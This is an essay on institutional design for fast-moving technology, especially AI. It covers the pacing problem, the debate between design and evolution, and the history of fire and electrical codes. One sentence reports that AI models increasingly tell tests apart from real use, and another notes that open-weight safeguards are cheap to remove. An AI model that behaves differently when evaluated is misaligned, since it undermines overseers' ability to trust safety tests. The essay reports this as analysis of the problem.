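# Designing institutions to protect society from fast technological change

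## Why institutions fall behind technology, and what a protective institution consists of

A designed institution is an organisation or set of rules that people create on purpose to do a stated job. Drug regulators, air-accident investigators and fire brigades are examples, and each protects the public from a danger that comes with something useful. Building an institution can take years, during which the technology it is meant to oversee may change several times. Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to change faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. Rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has made the problem acute, but scholars described it long before and disagreed about its exact source.

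### The pacing problem and its older relatives

The American sociologist William F. Ogburn gave an early and influential account of this idea in 1922, calling it "cultural lag". He distinguished a culture's material things, such as machines and factories, from the customs, laws and governments through which people adjust to them. The material things tend to change first, and for some time the old rules stay in force under conditions they do not fit.

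Ogburn tested this on industrial accidents in the United States. Under the common law, an injured worker had to sue the employer for negligence, which worked tolerably while tools were simple and accidents few. Machine industry multiplied the accidents, and the courts let employers off if a fellow worker had caused the injury, if the victim had been careless, or if the victim had accepted the risk by taking the job. Ogburn judged from figures on railways, coal and employment that the country needed automatic compensation for injured workers by some point between 1850 and 1870. Most of the heavily industrial states had such laws only by 1915, so the lag was about half a century.

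The main weakness of this measurement is its starting date, which depends on someone's judgment of when the law *should* have changed. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of the concept, critics attacked cultural lag as subjective, but many intellectuals kept using it, partly because it let them take sides on social questions while appearing only to measure. Ogburn accepted that a society might adapt before a technology changed, but thought this would require an unusual ability to plan and predict.

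In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that a technology's harms are hard to foresee early on, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". This is known as the Collingridge dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, traces both problems to a single process. A technology's effects become visible only as firms build it into products, sell those products at scale and work them into economic life, and by then a great deal depends on it. For example, people cannot see what cars will do to a city until it has a lot of them, and by then the city has laid out its suburbs around them.

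Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that writers cite the dilemma much more than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work. In much of that work, Collingridge argued that societies should keep several technical options open and prefer technologies whose errors are found quickly and cost little to correct. Collingridge treated long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure as warning signs, and found them in nuclear power and the American space shuttle. Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge paid little attention to how institutions should organise such decisions, and never explained how to determine who counts as affected by a technology or how those people would gain any influence over it.

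*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collected evidence that computing power and biological knowledge were growing exponentially, while legislatures, regulatory agencies and courts had become slower to react than they were some decades earlier. In one of its examples, the US Congress tied the requirements for cleaning up ozone pollution to the ozone standard of the day, in a statute that also obliged the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Any update would therefore make the requirements absurd if the agency enforced them as written. Congress could have foreseen this problem without forecasting any new technology, just by expecting science to advance.

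Slowness is only one of the difficulties. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) distinguishes four kinds of legal problem that follow technological change. A new technology may call for a law to ban, restrict or encourage it. People may be unsure how existing law applies to it. An existing rule may cover too much or too little once the technology is in use. A rule may also no longer serve any purpose. A faster legislature would help with some of these problems, but a single court ruling can resolve uncertainty about existing law just as well.

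### The evidence dilemma

The most widely endorsed statement of this problem for AI is the "evidence dilemma" described in the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The capabilities of general-purpose AI (systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks) change quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early risk entrenching ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed in the meantime.

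The evidence dilemma resembles the Collingridge dilemma, which concerns technologies that become hard to change once they are established. It adds that rules also become hard to change, so a bad early law may be as difficult to remove as a bad early technology.

Both the technology and the industry contribute to the delay in the evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, and that it has become more common for AI models to distinguish a test from real use. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep important information to themselves. An institution cannot remove the dilemma, but it can make it less severe by looking for evidence earlier, writing early rules that are easy to undo, and preparing to limit the damage from whatever it fails to foresee.

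### Monitoring, response capacity and adaptive regulation

Those tasks correspond to the parts of a protective institution. *Monitoring* is gathering and interpreting signs that a technology is causing harm or soon could. *Response capacity* is the people, powers, money and equipment ready to act on a warning. *Adaptive regulation* is a set of rules that includes a procedure for revising them as evidence arrives.

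A city's fire protection has all of these parts. Smoke detectors and alarm lines monitor for fires. The fire brigade is the response capacity, with its engines, access to hydrants and legal power to break down doors. The building code governs things like staircase width and wall materials, and a well-run city revises it every few years.

Without alarms, the fire brigade learns of a fire only when somebody in the street sees flames, and its engines arrive too late to do much good. Alarms without a brigade save lives by waking people up, but they save very few buildings. The building code determines how much the alarms and the brigade have to handle. If a tower has one wooden staircase, a crew that arrives within four minutes may still be unable to reach the upper floors.

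The code also depends on the other parts. Suppose residents begin charging electric bicycles in their hallways, and the code doesn't cover the batteries. Alarms go off, crews find that the fires block the way out, and investigators record this. If their reports reach the people who draft the code, the next edition can require chargers to be kept somewhere safer. Otherwise, the brigade will keep responding to fires of this kind.

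A smoke detector has a *trigger*, a condition that someone fixes in advance and that sets off a specified action when it is met. At a certain density of smoke, the alarm sounds without anyone having to decide that it should. The *response time* runs from the first sign of a problem to the moment a countermeasure takes effect, in this case from the first smoke to water on the flames. It is the sum of several stages, so a minute's delay in noticing the fire adds as much to it as a minute's delay in traffic.

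In one respect, the comparison makes the prospects for AI look better than they are. Cities had centuries of fires to learn this arrangement from, and fire stayed the same while they learned.

### Changing the technology and adapting society to it

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to reduce harm from AI. Capability-modifying interventions affect which AI capabilities developers create and who can use them. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests or release it in stages. *Adaptation* means adjusting other aspects of society to reduce the expected harm, "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse". The distinction is similar to the one between a building code that bans flammable cladding and a fire brigade that limits the damage fires do to existing buildings. Adaptation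 can work by avoiding a harmful use, defending against it or remedying its effects.

Climate policy already makes this distinction. Mitigation cuts emissions, while adaptation prepares for the warming that will happen anyway, for example by building flood defences or planting different crops. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

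Their main argument for doing more of it with AI is that the cost of training a model of a given capability falls quickly. Training GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took at least $4.6 million of computing by one estimate. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By a later count, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 used. A government that tries to control everyone able to build a model of a given capability will have to supervise ever smaller organisations, and eventually perhaps private individuals, which Bernardi and colleagues think impractical and undesirable. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that it learned in training, a small team can also often remove its safeguards cheaply. And restrictions can obstruct legitimate work. Removing a model's knowledge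 of virology might hinder a would-be bioterrorist, but it also hinders students and the scientists who study disease.

It is less clear how much adaptation can achieve by itself. Bernardi's essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes road safety as a success because deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Adaptations such as speed limits, safety campaigns and changing attitudes to drink-driving contributed, but so did changes to the car, such as seatbelts, crumple zones and airbags. The essay does not separate the effects of the two approaches, so the example supports using both more than it supports either one. Progress was also slow, as deaths began to fall well over half a century after cars first appeared. Bernardi and colleagues note that society also took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the harm. They concede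 that AI could create problems faster than society can put solutions in place, in some instances with permanent damage.

### Resilience

The term that connects these ideas, resilience, comes from ecology. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) distinguished two properties that ecologists had been treating as one. A stable system settles back into equilibrium quickly after a temporary disturbance, without swinging much on the way. A resilient system persists, because it can absorb a great deal of disturbance before the relationships that hold it together break down. A fish stock that fluctuates widely from year to year but never dies out is resilient but not very stable. Another stock might recover quickly from every ordinary season and then collapse after one very bad one.

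Writers on AI have borrowed the term with some changes. Bengio and colleagues use it for society's ability to absorb and recover from shocks, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure. Bernardi and colleagues use it for the capacity to adapt, which means repeatedly identifying and assessing risks, identifying and assessing possible adaptations, then carrying out the suitable ones and measuring their effects. In the full sense, resilience is a society's ability to absorb a shock, recover from it and adapt. A bank that restores its computers exactly as they were before a cyberattack has recovered but not adapted, so the same attack can work again.

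### Design, speed and proof

Scholars still disagree about whether anyone can design such an institution successfully. Bernardi and colleagues accept that some adaptation arises without a plan, but argue that adaptation usually benefits from deliberate effort. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that the future needs protection from the law. In Dickinson's reading of history, new technologies from the printing press to ChatGPT provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation that shields established firms, discourages experimentation and replaces long-standing legal principles with brittle special rules.

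A sensibly designed institution can still be too slow. A fire brigade with excellent crews protects almost nothing if it is an hour's drive from every fire. Even when an institution is fast, it is hard to prove that it works. A city that had no serious fires last year may have a superb brigade or may have been lucky, and nobody can tell which from the number of fires alone.

AI is advancing so quickly that there is little time to settle any of this. Bengio and colleagues report that by late 2025, AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about 30 minutes, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier. If task length kept growing at least threefold a year, and a legislature took two years to pass a statute, the newest systems would by then handle tasks at least nine times as long as when it began.

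## Deciding whether to design protection or let it evolve

A government worried about AI could create an institution to protect society, or leave firms, customers, insurers and courts to work out protections as harms appear. Supporters of both approaches want protection, but they disagree about whether planners can identify the important dangers in advance, or whether society does better when many people try different things and keep what works.

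### The case against design

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that planners lack the knowledge they need. An economy runs largely on knowledge of a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Millions of people each hold a little of this knowledge, and it goes out of date before anyone can collect it in one office and use it. Prices coordinate these people anyway. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and buyers around the world use less, though few of them have heard of the mine. Hayek later called this a *spontaneous order*, a working arrangement that arises from many people's separate choices without anyone planning it. His argument implies that officials who don't know how each hospital, school and law firm uses an AI model will write rules that suit few of them.

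Prices reflect only the costs that somebody has to pay, though, and Hayek accepted this. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he allowed that a law might ban a poisonous substance or require precautions in its use, and pointed out that a factory's owner does not bear all the harm from its smoke. His argument is also much stronger against some institutions than others. A body that tells every hospital how to use AI needs an impossible amount of local knowledge, whereas collecting hospitals' accident reports is one way of obtaining that knowledge.

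The political scientist Charles Lindblom found a similar difficulty inside government. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he argued that officials cannot list every value a policy affects or trace all its consequences, but they can compare the present policy with a few slightly different ones. They know roughly what a small change will do because they have watched the present policy at work, and they can correct a mistake with the next change. People who disagree about ultimate aims can also often agree on a small change. Lindblom therefore expected a series of small changes to achieve more than a comprehensive plan.

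Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist, replied in 1964 that this works only when existing policy is broadly satisfactory and when both the problem and the available remedies stay much the same from year to year. General-purpose AI does not meet these conditions well. Many countries started with almost no policy on it, so a small change would still leave them with almost none.

Aaron Wildavsky, another American political scientist, applied this way of thinking to technological danger in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, in which a central authority predicts dangers and prevents them, with resilience, which means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. Many predicted dangers never materialise, and many real ones come as a surprise. Money spent preparing for one predicted danger does little good if the prediction is wrong, while wealth, knowledge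 and skilled people help against almost any danger. On this view, a country that spends its whole health budget on a vaccine against one expected strain is worse prepared than one that spends it on laboratories and nurses. Technologies that cause harm can also prevent it, so a society that forbids a technology until someone proves it harmless gives up some safety. Wildavsky concluded that a society becomes safer by trying things on a small scale, correcting its errors and building up general resources.

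The philosopher Robert Goodin had already objected to such reasoning in *No Moral Nukes* (1980), an article on nuclear power. Goodin argued that trial and error is a sensible way to learn about risks only if the errors will be small and people will recognise them in time to correct them. Wildavsky answered that people discover dangers through small, dispersed trials before the dangers grow large. That is a good answer for a technology whose small failures resemble its large ones. Wildavsky also accepted that anticipation makes sense when people can predict a danger and know what to do about it. General resources also need organising, which is a job for a designed institution. For example, nurses and laboratories will stop an epidemic sooner if somebody has arranged beforehand who reports to whom.

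The best-known catalogue of failed designs is *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the American political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott. It describes German foresters who, from the late eighteenth century, replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of Norway spruce, which were easy to count and harvest. The first planting grew well. Later ones did badly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and deadwood that helped to keep the soil fertile. Scott cites one estimate that production fell by 20 to 30%. He found a similar pattern in Soviet collective farms and in Tanzania's forced villages of the 1970s. Officials simplify a society to measure it, then rebuild it to match the simplification, which destroys practical knowledge they never recorded. A sceptic can conclude that large schemes of improvement tend to fail for reasons their designers cannot see.

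Scott's own conclusion was narrower. The worst disasters also required an overconfident faith in scientific planning, a state willing to use force and a population too weak to resist. Simplification alone rarely causes disaster, since every tax office simplifies the society it deals with. Someone founding an AI institution could follow all of Scott's advice to planners, which was to take small steps, prefer reversible actions, expect surprises and leave room for the people affected to improve the scheme.

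Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, turned the sceptical arguments into a rule for policy in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to experiment with new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. His reasons are that nobody can foresee a technology's benefits, that rules written to prevent the worst cases also prevent the best ones, and that courts, competition and consumer-protection agencies can deal with actual harm afterwards. His main evidence is the commercial internet, which grew in the United States in the 1990s under deliberately light regulation.

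The internet is only one case, and a remedy after the fact also requires a victim who is alive, knows what caused the harm and can find somebody able to pay for it. Thierer allows preventive rules where the harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, but few dangers meet all five conditions in advance. Refrigerants' damage to the ozone layer, for example, was not immediate, and nobody knew about it for decades.

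### The case for design

Supporters of design can accept that markets supply a great deal of safety. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen 2024) describes a "safety loop" in which buyers abandon a product that hurts them quickly and visibly, and competitors learn from the failure. For example, in 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot named Tay on Twitter, and it soon picked up racial slurs from its users. According to *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026), embarrassments like this helped push AI companies to develop training methods that make models behave better. Airlines are an even better example, with deaths per passenger down roughly fiftyfold in 50 years. When Nielsen asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single change he would make if he could make any, he chose rear-facing seats, which are very slightly safer but which passengers hate.

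The loop works badly when harm is slow, hard to see or borne by people other than the buyer, as with asbestos, cigarettes and carbon dioxide. It worked at first for refrigerators. Early ones used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). CFCs were safer in the home but damaged the ozone layer, which buyers would not notice, and governments eventually phased them out by treaty. This was easier because DuPont, the largest producer, had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and stood to profit from the change.

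Nielsen expects many of AI's harms to resemble the damage from CFCs. They may stay hidden in the models for a long time, arise from collective progress with no single culprit, and come from the same knowledge as the benefits. For example, scientists designing viruses for gene therapy want them to evade the patient's immune system, and a model that helps with this has learned something that is also useful for making a dangerous virus. If Nielsen is right, competition between AI companies will fail to provide a large part of the safety needed, and somebody will have to provide it deliberately.

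A new institution may do no better than a failing market, since its officials can end up serving the industry they oversee or misusing their powers. Another option is to repair the market by taxing companies for the harm they do to third parties. Nielsen takes this option seriously, but the harm is hard to price. By his figures, the Obama administration put the social cost of a tonne of carbon emissions at roughly $50, the Trump administration at less than $10 and the Biden administration at more than $200. Pricing the danger latent in an AI model would be harder still, because nobody knows how to measure it, whereas emissions can be measured.

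Market and non-market safety are also harder to separate than Nielsen's examples suggest. One of his examples is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, which entered service in 1952. Three Comets had broken up in flight by 1954. Nielsen originally blamed the aircraft's square windows and said that the industry quickly learned to make round ones. He later corrected this, because the story about the windows is a myth, although the manufacturer did strengthen the cabin. Customers gave the manufacturer an incentive to fix the aircraft, but it learned what was wrong from investigators working for the British government, who pieced together the wreckage of one Comet and repeatedly pressurised the fuselage of another in a water tank until it failed.

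Another argument for design is that trial and error fails when nobody can undo the error. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, which they expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would stay inert. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Eight years earlier, physicists had investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, and had correctly concluded that it would not. Nielsen is glad that the mistake was about the lithium rather than the atmosphere, because people survived it and could learn from it.

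Suppose that each new experiment has a small probability *p* of causing an error that ends everything. The chance of getting through *n* experiments is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, the chance of surviving 100 experiments is about 37%. People may also learn nothing from the successful experiments about how to avoid the fatal one. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Nielsen quotes, wrote in 1955 that the only apparent safeguard against dangerous technology was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". Small decisions offer little protection if a single incorrect one could end everything. So if a technology could cause such an error, people have to look for it beforehand, and they need some kind of organisation to do that.

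This argument depends on such errors being possible. Nielsen uses "recipes for ruin" to mean cheap, simple procedures with which a small group could do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen thinks people or machines are likely to find some eventually, but presents this as an intuition, and suspects it persuades economists less than physicists and chemists because economists have less feeling for what the physical world might contain. A tiny chance of ruin could also justify forbidding almost anything, including research that would protect people from another catastrophe. And an institution powerful enough to prevent every dangerous experiment might itself be a mistake that nobody could reverse. The argument is therefore a good reason to design protection against a specific irreversible harm with a plausible mechanism, but a much weaker reason to control a technology in general.

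In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba uses history to argue for designing protection. He writes on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the AI company OpenAI. "No general purpose technology ever made itself safe", he says, referring to technologies such as fire and electricity that reshape a whole society. After Thomas Edison's power station began lighting Manhattan in 1882, electricity started fires and killed workers and bystanders, until people introduced insulated wires, circuit breakers, testing laboratories and a national electrical code. Zaremba reckons that society took millennia to become resilient to fire and decades to become resilient to electricity, while AI is advancing within years. He concludes that people must build the protections alongside the technology.

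Few opponents of design would deny this history. Hayek and Wildavsky could say that inventors, firms and insurers made electricity safe by each designing protections for the problem in front of them, without anyone designing the whole system. Zaremba's examples fit that description fairly well. Underwriters Laboratories, one of the testing bodies he mentions, got its early funding from fire insurers, who had to pay for the damage. Zaremba's conclusion therefore rests on speed. If unplanned protection took decades and AI allows only years, it will come too late this time. The Foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI's success, and asking society to adapt to AI costs the company less than slowing AI down would.

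### How fast institutions evolve without a designer

In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), the anthropologists Joseph Soltis and Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson tried to measure how fast cultural group selection works. This is an unplanned process, and the idea goes back to Darwin. Suppose some groups have customs that make them stronger, such as a good way of settling quarrels. If groups without those customs tend to lose wars and disappear, the customs will spread even though nobody adopted them to strengthen the group. How fast they spread depends on how often groups disappear.

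Soltis, Boyd and Richerson gathered anthropologists' records of conflicts between clans and other small groups in New Guinea. In *The New Guinea Puzzle*, Turchin summarises their data: between 1.6% and 31.3% of clans died out per 25-year generation, depending on the people studied, with a median of 16.7%. Among the Mae Enga, one of the best-documented cases, the rate was 18%. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* gives a single rate of 10% every 25 years from the same study, so the summary figure depends on how the cases are combined. A clan that died out ceased to exist as a group, but most of its members survived and joined other clans.

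Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used such rates to estimate that a single trait that benefits the group would take roughly 500 to 1,000 years to spread. A simplified calculation gives similar numbers. If only clans without the trait die out, a fraction *e* of them each generation, and surviving clans fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers, the ratio of clans with the trait to clans without it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *e*) per generation. For the trait to go from 10% of clans to 90%, that ratio has to rise from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase, which takes ln 81 ÷ −ln(1 − *e*) generations. That is 24 generations, or about 600 years, if *e* is 16.7%, and 42 generations, or a little over 1,000 years, if *e* is 10%.

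These assumptions make evolution look more effective than it is, because real clans with excellent customs sometimes lose wars too. *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, 2002) also acknowledges that the New Guinea cases contained little information about which customs selection might have favoured. Larger groups disappear even more slowly than clans. Turchin points out that New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, a sign that whole peoples rarely vanish there even though their clans do. If national institutions for AI could improve only through this kind of selection, the world would have to wait for nations to fail.

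Selection can be faster when one side's advantage is large. Richerson and colleagues describe the Nuer, cattle herders in southern Sudan, whose customs for marriage payments helped them maintain larger tribes than the neighbouring Dinka. This let them field more fighters and expand rapidly into Dinka territory in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

The 500-to-1,000-year estimate from New Guinea leaves out the main ways institutions spread today. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a review of the field, distinguishes competition between groups from decisions by individuals, who may copy a successful group or move to it. *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (Boyd and Richerson 2002) uses a mathematical model to show that imitation can spread useful norms quickly. *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale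 cooperation* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich 2011) says that new norms and practices often take over a population in less than a generation. A legislature can also copy a foreign law within a year or two, or write a new one. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, whose criticisms *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* discusses, doubts that selection explains much cultural change, because people learn from many sources at once instead of faithfully copying one. The estimate therefore shows how slow evolution is when groups learn nothing from each other, and it is a poor basis for forecasting AI regulation.

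Imitation works poorly for practices that outsiders can't observe. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* illustrates this with two hypothetical innovations among fishing crews. Rival crews can see a radio antenna on a boat and copy it, but they can't see a good system of bookkeeping, so good bookkeeping may spread only because crews without it go out of business. Preventive institutions are more like the bookkeeping, because outsiders can rarely tell their successes from luck. Somebody also has to build the first working institution before anyone can copy it.

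### Designing in small pieces

The philosopher Karl Popper shared much of Hayek's distrust of grand plans but still wanted people to design institutions. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he contrasted utopian engineering, which rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint, with piecemeal engineering, which typically reforms one institution at a time. Popper argued that nobody can predict everything a reform will do, so reformers have to learn from their mistakes. If they change everything at once, they cannot learn, because they cannot tell which change caused which result. A mistake in a single institution, such as unemployment insurance or an arbitration court, also does limited damage and is fairly easy to correct. Popper advised reformers to begin with the most urgent evils, because people agree about those more readily than about what an ideal society would look like.

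This method is more demanding than Lindblom's because a piecemeal engineer has to say what a reform should achieve and then look hard for signs that it has failed. Officials who only take small steps can do so for decades without learning anything. The method also doesn't assume that people designed most of the institutions that work. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper wrote that people had consciously designed only a minority of social institutions and that the rest had simply grown, but he saw no reason not to examine and repair those too.

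*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) recommends something similar for AI. Paz objects to laws that sort AI systems into fixed categories of risk, because companies can split up or relabel their products to stay out of the strict categories. The harm then moves to places where officials aren't looking, and the regulated area appears to improve. Paz wants regulators to treat each rule as an experiment on a system that reacts to it, explore its effects in simulations first, and revise it as evidence arrives. Paz argues from the general theory of complex systems and doesn't establish how often AI rules displace harm in practice.

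Paz also accepts that some developments become irreversible, which exposes the main weakness in Popper's method. Revising a rule doesn't help people who have already been permanently harmed. The pacing problem affects Popper's method too, since officials may not finish evaluating a reform until the products it covers are no longer in use.

The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected the best evidence that ordinary people can design institutions that last. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that kept shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems productive, in some cases for centuries, without state control or division into private property. Many economists had expected users to ruin such resources without one or the other. In Valencia, 84 farmers who shared two canals met in 1435 to draw up formal rules for the water. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a regulation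 of 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter, a limit that neighbours could easily check.

The users of these arrangements wrote the rules themselves and changed them when they worked badly, so the arrangements were neither spontaneous orders nor the work of a distant planner. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishers spent more than a decade experimenting with ways to stop fights over the best spots. They settled on a list of sites, a lottery for starting positions and a daily rotation that gave every boat a turn at the good places. Enforcement took very little effort, because a fisher who found someone else in their assigned spot had every reason to object.

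Ostrom compared the long-lived institutions with fragile and failed ones and found eight features that the lasting ones tended to share. Their rules make clear who may use the resource, suit local conditions, and can be changed with the help of the people who live under them. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users, and penalties start small and rise with repeated offences. The users also have a cheap way to settle disputes and enough recognition from the government to run their own affairs, and larger systems contain smaller ones that handle local matters. People design such institutions deliberately, but still draw on the local knowledge that Hayek valued.

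This is harder to do for AI. *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, 2003) argues that a commons is easier to govern when people can monitor it cheaply and exclude outsiders, and when the resource, its users and their technology change at a moderate rate. AI changes quickly, anyone can download a published model, and the people it harms may have no connection with its developers. Ostrom's approach looks more promising for smaller groups, such as banks that face the same AI-assisted fraud. They know one another, suffer the losses themselves and can see when a shared rule has stopped working.

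### If AI's effects arrive slowly

Much of the case for designing institutions now depends on AI affecting society quickly. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute that it will in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. A model can improve in months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it, train staff and change its procedures. Factories took about 40 years to get the main benefits of electricity, because their owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades as well, which would give institutions time to adjust.

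They favour resilience over attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Like Bernardi and colleagues, they doubt that such restrictions can hold as training becomes cheaper. They add that restrictions would leave society dependent on a few systems, whose failure would then do more damage. They prefer measures that help under many forecasts, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger defences against cyberattacks. This is close to Wildavsky's outlook, although somebody still has to design a reporting system. Nielsen, who is much more worried about AI than they are, agrees that safety depends on the world around a model as well as on the model.

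Narayanan and Kapoor later clarified their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They explained that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, so there are many opportunities to intervene between a new capability and its effects. They added that "normal" does not mean unimportant. Later that year they published a joint article with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. The two groups agreed that AI with the full range of human abilities would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon, and that governments should get better at following what the AI industry is doing.

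The comparison with electricity is least convincing for deliberate misuse, because a criminal group can use a new model to break into computers without retraining a workforce or satisfying a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that defenders can use the same tools, but Zaremba notes that organisations with few resources will struggle to deploy AI-based defences quickly enough. Slow adoption may leave these organisations exposed. Fast progress in capabilities removes one source of delay, since organisations don't have to wait as long for models to become good enough. It does not refute *AI as Normal Technology*, whose argument is about what happens after capabilities improve. A government might therefore have decades to prepare for some of AI's effects on employment but far less time to prepare for cyberattacks.

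### Reversibility, visibility and independent trials

The choice between design and evolution depends above all on whether people can reverse the harm. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day, and the industry learned from the episode with little harm done. But a company that publishes the weights of a dangerous model cannot recall the copies. Nielsen cites a 2023 study in which researchers spent only a few hundred dollars on further training for an openly available language model and made it far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. Wildavsky's advice suits failures like Tay, but society needs protection against a pandemic virus in place before the first serious error.

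The visibility of harm matters because customers and courts respond to what they can see and trace. A plane crash is obvious within minutes. But if AI companions slow some children's social development, parents may not notice for years, and researchers will struggle to separate the effect from other influences on the children. Hidden harm is a strong reason to design a way to monitor it, but a weaker reason to design the rules in advance, because existing institutions may deal with the harm well enough once people can see it.

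Evolution also needs many independent trials, so that most people survive each failure and can learn from it. If 50 hospitals adopt 50 different diagnostic systems, one bad system harms the patients of one hospital, and the other 49 learn what to avoid. If all 50 buy products built on the same model, they have run a single trial, and a flaw in that model can affect patients at every hospital at once. The hospitals can't ensure variety by choosing separately, because each may have good reasons to choose the most popular model. Someone who oversees all of them could require a few to keep using a system built on a different model.

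## Learning how earlier protections were built

Zaremba argues that societies made fire and electricity safe by adding protections "layer by layer", and should now do the same for AI. A less encouraging reading of this history is that unconnected groups added most of the layers, one at a time and after people had died. Five questions about each technology help test these readings: when the harm first appeared, when a working protection first existed, whether a disaster came before it, who designed it, and what happened to the harm afterwards.

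### Fire and electricity

People lost cities to fire for thousands of years before they had much protection. In 1667, a year after a fire destroyed about 13,000 houses, London required new houses to be built of brick or stone. In 1911, a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 workers, some of them trapped behind a locked door. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which publishes many American fire codes, traces its code on building exits, first published in 1927, to that fire.

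Babrauskas (2020), in *Fire Safety*, fitted a curve to American records and found that yearly fire deaths fell from 9.13 per 100,000 people in 1913 to 1.04 in 2018. Building codes, smoke detectors and better-equipped fire brigades helped. So did better schooling, better medical care, a decline in smoking, and central heating, which replaced dangerous kerosene heaters. Babrauskas doubts that statistics can separate these causes.

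The National Safety Council's *Fire-related Fatalities and Injuries* reports that total fire deaths fell by 40% between 1980 and 2024, while deaths per 1,000 reported home fires rose from 7.1 to 8.9. Total deaths therefore fell because there were fewer reported fires. Smoke alarms may be part of the reason, since people who notice a fire early can often put it out without reporting it.

Protection against fire also needs upkeep. American fire deaths rose 37% between 2012 and 2024, while the population grew by less than 10%. Schaenman and Sondik, in *Downward Trend in U.S. Fire Death Rate Has Reversed*, suspect that fire departments have let their prevention work slacken, but say that the causes need more study. Fire safety is expensive too. Nielsen cites an estimate that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on it as of 2014.

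Protection against electrical fires started much sooner. In May 1881 Thomas Edison assured New York's fire insurers that his lighting system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". New England had at least 23 electrical fires by the end of that year, according to the textbook *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*. That October, nearly a year before Edison's power station opened in Manhattan, the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' association, adopted rules for insulating wires, fastening them and giving them spare capacity.

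A national standard took longer. Earley (2021), in *125 and Counting*, explains that by 1896 the country had five incompatible electrical codes. That March, 23 people met in New York to write a single one. They represented insurers, engineers, architects, telegraph companies and manufacturers such as General Electric. They took the best rules from the five codes and from German and English practice, sent a draft to 1,200 people for comment, and published the National Electrical Code in 1897. The insurers wanted to prevent fires, but they also had reasons to avoid overly strict rules. According to the minutes of the first meeting, London's Board of Trade had made its rules so conservative that business stagnated, and without new shops and wiring there would be no insurance premiums.

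Underwriters Laboratories also began small. Its founder, William Merrill, inspected electrical installations at the Chicago world's fair of 1893. He then opened a laboratory with $350 of equipment and signed his first test report in March 1894, as Brady recounts in *129 Years*.

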